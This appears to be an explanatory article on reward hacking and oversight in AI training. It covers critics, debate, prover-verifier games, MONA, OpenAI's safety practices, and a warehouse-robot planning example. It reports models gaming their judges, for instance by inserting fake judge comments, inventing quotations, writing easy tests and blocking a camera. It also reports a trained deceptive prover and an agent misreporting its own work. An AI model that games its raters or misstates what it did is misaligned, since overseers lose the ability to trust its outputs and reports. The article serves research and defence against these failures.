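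More recent work suggests that anything meant to help the rater also has to be updated as the policy trains. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments with debate, described below, critics that stayed fixed while the policy trained were no better than having no critic.

### At evaluation: keep a reference out of training

A developer needs at least one measure of quality that is never used as a reward in training. It could be a panel of experts, a set of hidden tests or a simulator's record, provided it uses evidence that the training rater lacked. A second AI judge is a weaker choice, because GPT-4.1 gave high marks to a policy that had learned to game a different judge.

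Even a good reference becomes less reliable if the developer keeps choosing whatever scores best on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a policy that each do good work exactly 70% of the time, and checks 400 outputs from each. By chance, the scores will typically be off by about 2.3 points, and the best of the 20 will on average score a little over 74%. Checking that version on new prompts would show that its advantage was due to luck.

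New prompts won't expose a mistake in the reference. Suppose the reference overrates confident answers, and some of the 20 versions are more confident than others. Choosing the top scorer then tends to select for confidence. If the developer trains 20 more versions from the winner and chooses again, the reference has become the rater in a slow, manual kind of reinforcement learning.

Selection gives the policy much less information about the reference than reward does. Choosing one version out of 64 passes on at most six bits, whereas a training run can score hundreds of thousands of outputs. A few choices do little harm, but hundreds can do a lot of harm, as when Wahi's automatic loops adopted an empty rubric through selection alone. One solution is to use one reference for everyday decisions and reserve another for the decision to release. If the policy fails that check and the developer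 retrains it in response, the next release needs a new reserved reference.

### Critiques for human reviewers

Giving raters more time does not always make them reliable. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters may do better if another model points out where to look.

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise computer code. Contractors first inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the team knew about at least one real fault in each program. OpenAI then trained the model on human ratings of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs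 as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

A critic trained on ratings can game its raters too. A reviewer who can't tell whether a bug is real may reward a complaint that merely sounds expert. The inserted bugs limit this problem, because a critic that misses a known bug has failed, however expert its critique sounds. They are less useful for detecting false alarms, since the program may contain other real bugs that nobody has recorded. Asking the critic for evidence that a reviewer can check quickly, such as an input that makes the program crash, would help reviewers identify false alarms.

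### Debate

Debate takes the idea further by rewarding one model for finding fault with another. In the original 2018 proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that false claims are easier to attack than true ones, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

The hard questions in the earlier worked example show how much depends on that hope. The rater scored correct answers 1.0 and convincing errors 0.9, and strong optimisation produced 21% correct answers and 78% convincing errors. If a critic exposes half of the convincing errors, their average score falls to 0.5, and the same optimisation produces 93% correct answers and 6% convincing errors. But if the critic also persuades the rater to reject half of the correct answers, the average score for correct answers falls to 0.55. Optimisation then produces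 12% correct answers and 75% convincing errors, so accuracy is lower than with no critic.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and did not see the answer key.

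In the ordinary run, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward, r, was the share of votes in favour. In the debate run, the same policy also played a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting. The solver's reward was still r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

The ordinary policy soon gamed the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy fell while the reward rose. With debate, these tricks were absent late in training, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same.

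| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The table probably understates debate's practical value, because the researchers needed the answer key to find each run's peak. A developer with only the judge's scores could easily train past the peak without noticing. That would lower accuracy a lot in the ordinary run but only a little with debate, where accuracy stayed near its peak.

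Two simpler remedies failed. The policy gamed the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it scored one. In Pref-GRPO, by contrast, comparing pictures made training more stable, though that experiment also used a different judge. Making the solver number its steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

### Critics that game the judge

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restrained the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every round because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers think debate training will, by default, teach players to game the judge unless something limits them. They used limits of 50 to 150 words, but admit that a short critique may not be able to explain a subtle error.

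One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but attacking them brought more reward, so it learned to quibble over the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critique helped, and training with the weakened judge then produced a policy almost as accurate as training with the normal judge and a single critique.

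A further experiment suggests that the judge was limiting the critic's progress. The critic learned to judge solutions correctly when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can reach the right verdict and still fail to persuade a judge that rarely changes its answer or changes it erratically.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment from the same year by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were already too easy for the Wells team's policy at the start. Both experiments used maths, where a false step can in principle be shown to be false. On a question such as whether a summary is fair, an honest critic may have no such decisive evidence to point to.

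### Do people judge better after a debate?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied human judges who began with mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. The five experiments had 507 participants. In the basic version, each person chose a claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

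The researchers arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the share of judges who chose the true claim from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy there went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Consultancy is closer to ordinary preference-based training, where a rater hears only from the model being rated.

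Debate helped, but over 40% of the judges still chose the false claim afterward. On a related claim that was not the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The accuracy of groups using weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. None of the methods tested for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. Developers who want to automate oversight therefore can't assume that what helps a person will also help a weaker model.

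Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters against their judges, so their experiment shows how people respond to ordinary debaters, not to debaters trained over thousands of rounds to persuade them. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability. In all four games, though, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

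### Training the checker and the solver together

Kenton's judge was never trained on its mistakes, whereas a *prover-verifier game* trains the judge as well as the model it judges. OpenAI tested one in 2024 on primary-school maths problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted. In its helpful role those solutions had to be correct, and in its sneaky role they had to be wrong. The team then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

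Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By contrast, when OpenAI rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder to follow, and hurried people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking them.

In its sneaky role, the prover keeps exposing the verifier's current weaknesses by producing wrong answers that the verifier accepts. But the game needs an answer key to train the verifier and to decide which prover to reward, so it can't directly help where people's ratings are the only measure. A developer could train on problems with known answers and hope that the clear style carries over to others. The game also trains the model to deceive people. They got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training went on, so the developer has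 to make sure the model is released only in its helpful role.

### Approving one step at a time

Some gaming takes several steps. An agent might write weak tests first and then a poor program that passes them. No single step looks terrible, and a rater who sees only the passing tests will reward the whole sequence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for everything that follows:

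credit for step t = reward at step t + all later rewards

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It cuts out the later rewards and adds a forecast by the rater:

credit for step t = reward at step t + rater's approval of step t

The rater judges whether a step seems likely to lead to a good result. The policy does not need to look ahead, because later events cannot raise its reward for that step. Training therefore gives it no incentive to set up a trick that raises its reward only at a later step.

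In two of the experiments, MONA prevented gaming that the researchers did not need to detect. In the first, a language model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, it earned approval for the tests themselves and kept writing useful ones. In the second, an agent in a simple grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended.

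MONA does not prevent tricks that fit within one step. If a single misleading paragraph wins the rater's approval, training will still reinforce it. The method also depends on the rater's foresight, so the policy may never learn a good plan whose first step looks pointless to the rater. Raters must also approve a step before they know its outcome. If they approve it because they have seen that it worked, their approval again rewards the step for its later effects.

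### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI changed its training procedures after the attack on Hugging Face. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company says it has not yet reached its aim of full safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power.

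The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for automated and manual reviews of training data, and for graders that penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. They also say automated graders should not see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which would make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

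Developers can break that rule by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the effects.

Penalising a model when a detector catches it attempting to cheat makes the detector part of the training reward. A low detection rate could then mean either that the model has stopped cheating or that it has switched to cheats the detector misses. The developer needs a second detector that never affects training, for the same reason that it needs a separate reference for quality.

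OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of development, from research to use by employees to public release. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release partly because it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. Such dishonesty would easily fool a rater who reads only the agent's own summary of its work. The report does not establish whether training on ratings caused it.

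These are mostly OpenAI's own descriptions, but outside evidence may follow. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations will examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

### A worked example: a robot that packs boxes

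Suppose a company wants to train a warehouse robot to pack orders. A well-packed box contains the right items, undamaged, with the heavy ones at the bottom. A vision-language model scores each attempt from video. The company can afford to have people open and inspect 2,000 boxes, which it might divide as follows.

| Stage | Boxes that people open | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 600, half at random and half with suspected faults | Whether to repair the judge |
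| At three points during training | 900, all approved by the judge | Whether to continue |
| After training | 500, at random | Whether to use the robot |

A human check is most useful when it brings in evidence the judge did not have. When the judge rates packed boxes from video, human inspectors must open the boxes. If they only watched the same video, they might notice a wrong item the judge missed, but they couldn't see a cracked glass under a layer of paper.

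Before training, the robot packs a few thousand boxes. Inspectors sort the faults they find into types, such as broken items, missing items and similar-looking substitutes. The company then applies Luo and colleagues' check to each type. If boxes with missing items score above average, training will probably produce more of them. A set of scales would fix that fault and cost less than a better judge. For other faults, the company could add a camera, or re-render the judge's frames if the robot trains in a simulator.

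During training, the judge approves or rejects each placement separately, before it sees the finished box, so the robot gets no reward at an early step for hiding a mistake it will make later. A second model acts as critic and must point to a moment in the video when something went wrong. The judge or an inspector can check that moment in seconds.

The 900 inspections during training concentrate on boxes the judge approved, because those are the attempts training reinforces. Suppose the judge approves 40% of boxes, and 5% of those are badly packed. Opening 300 approved boxes would turn up about 15 of these false positives, compared with about six in 300 random boxes. If the next inspection finds 36 bad boxes among 300 approved ones, the judge is approving worse work than before, and the company should pause and look at what the bad boxes have in common. A rise from 15 to 21 could easily be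 chance.

The last 500 boxes should contain products that the robot did not handle in training, and the inspectors should not know the judge's scores. If about 90% of the boxes are good, a sample of this size estimates the true figure to within roughly three percentage points. If the robot fails, the company can use the results to find out why and retrain it, but must then pay for another 500 inspections before trusting the next version.
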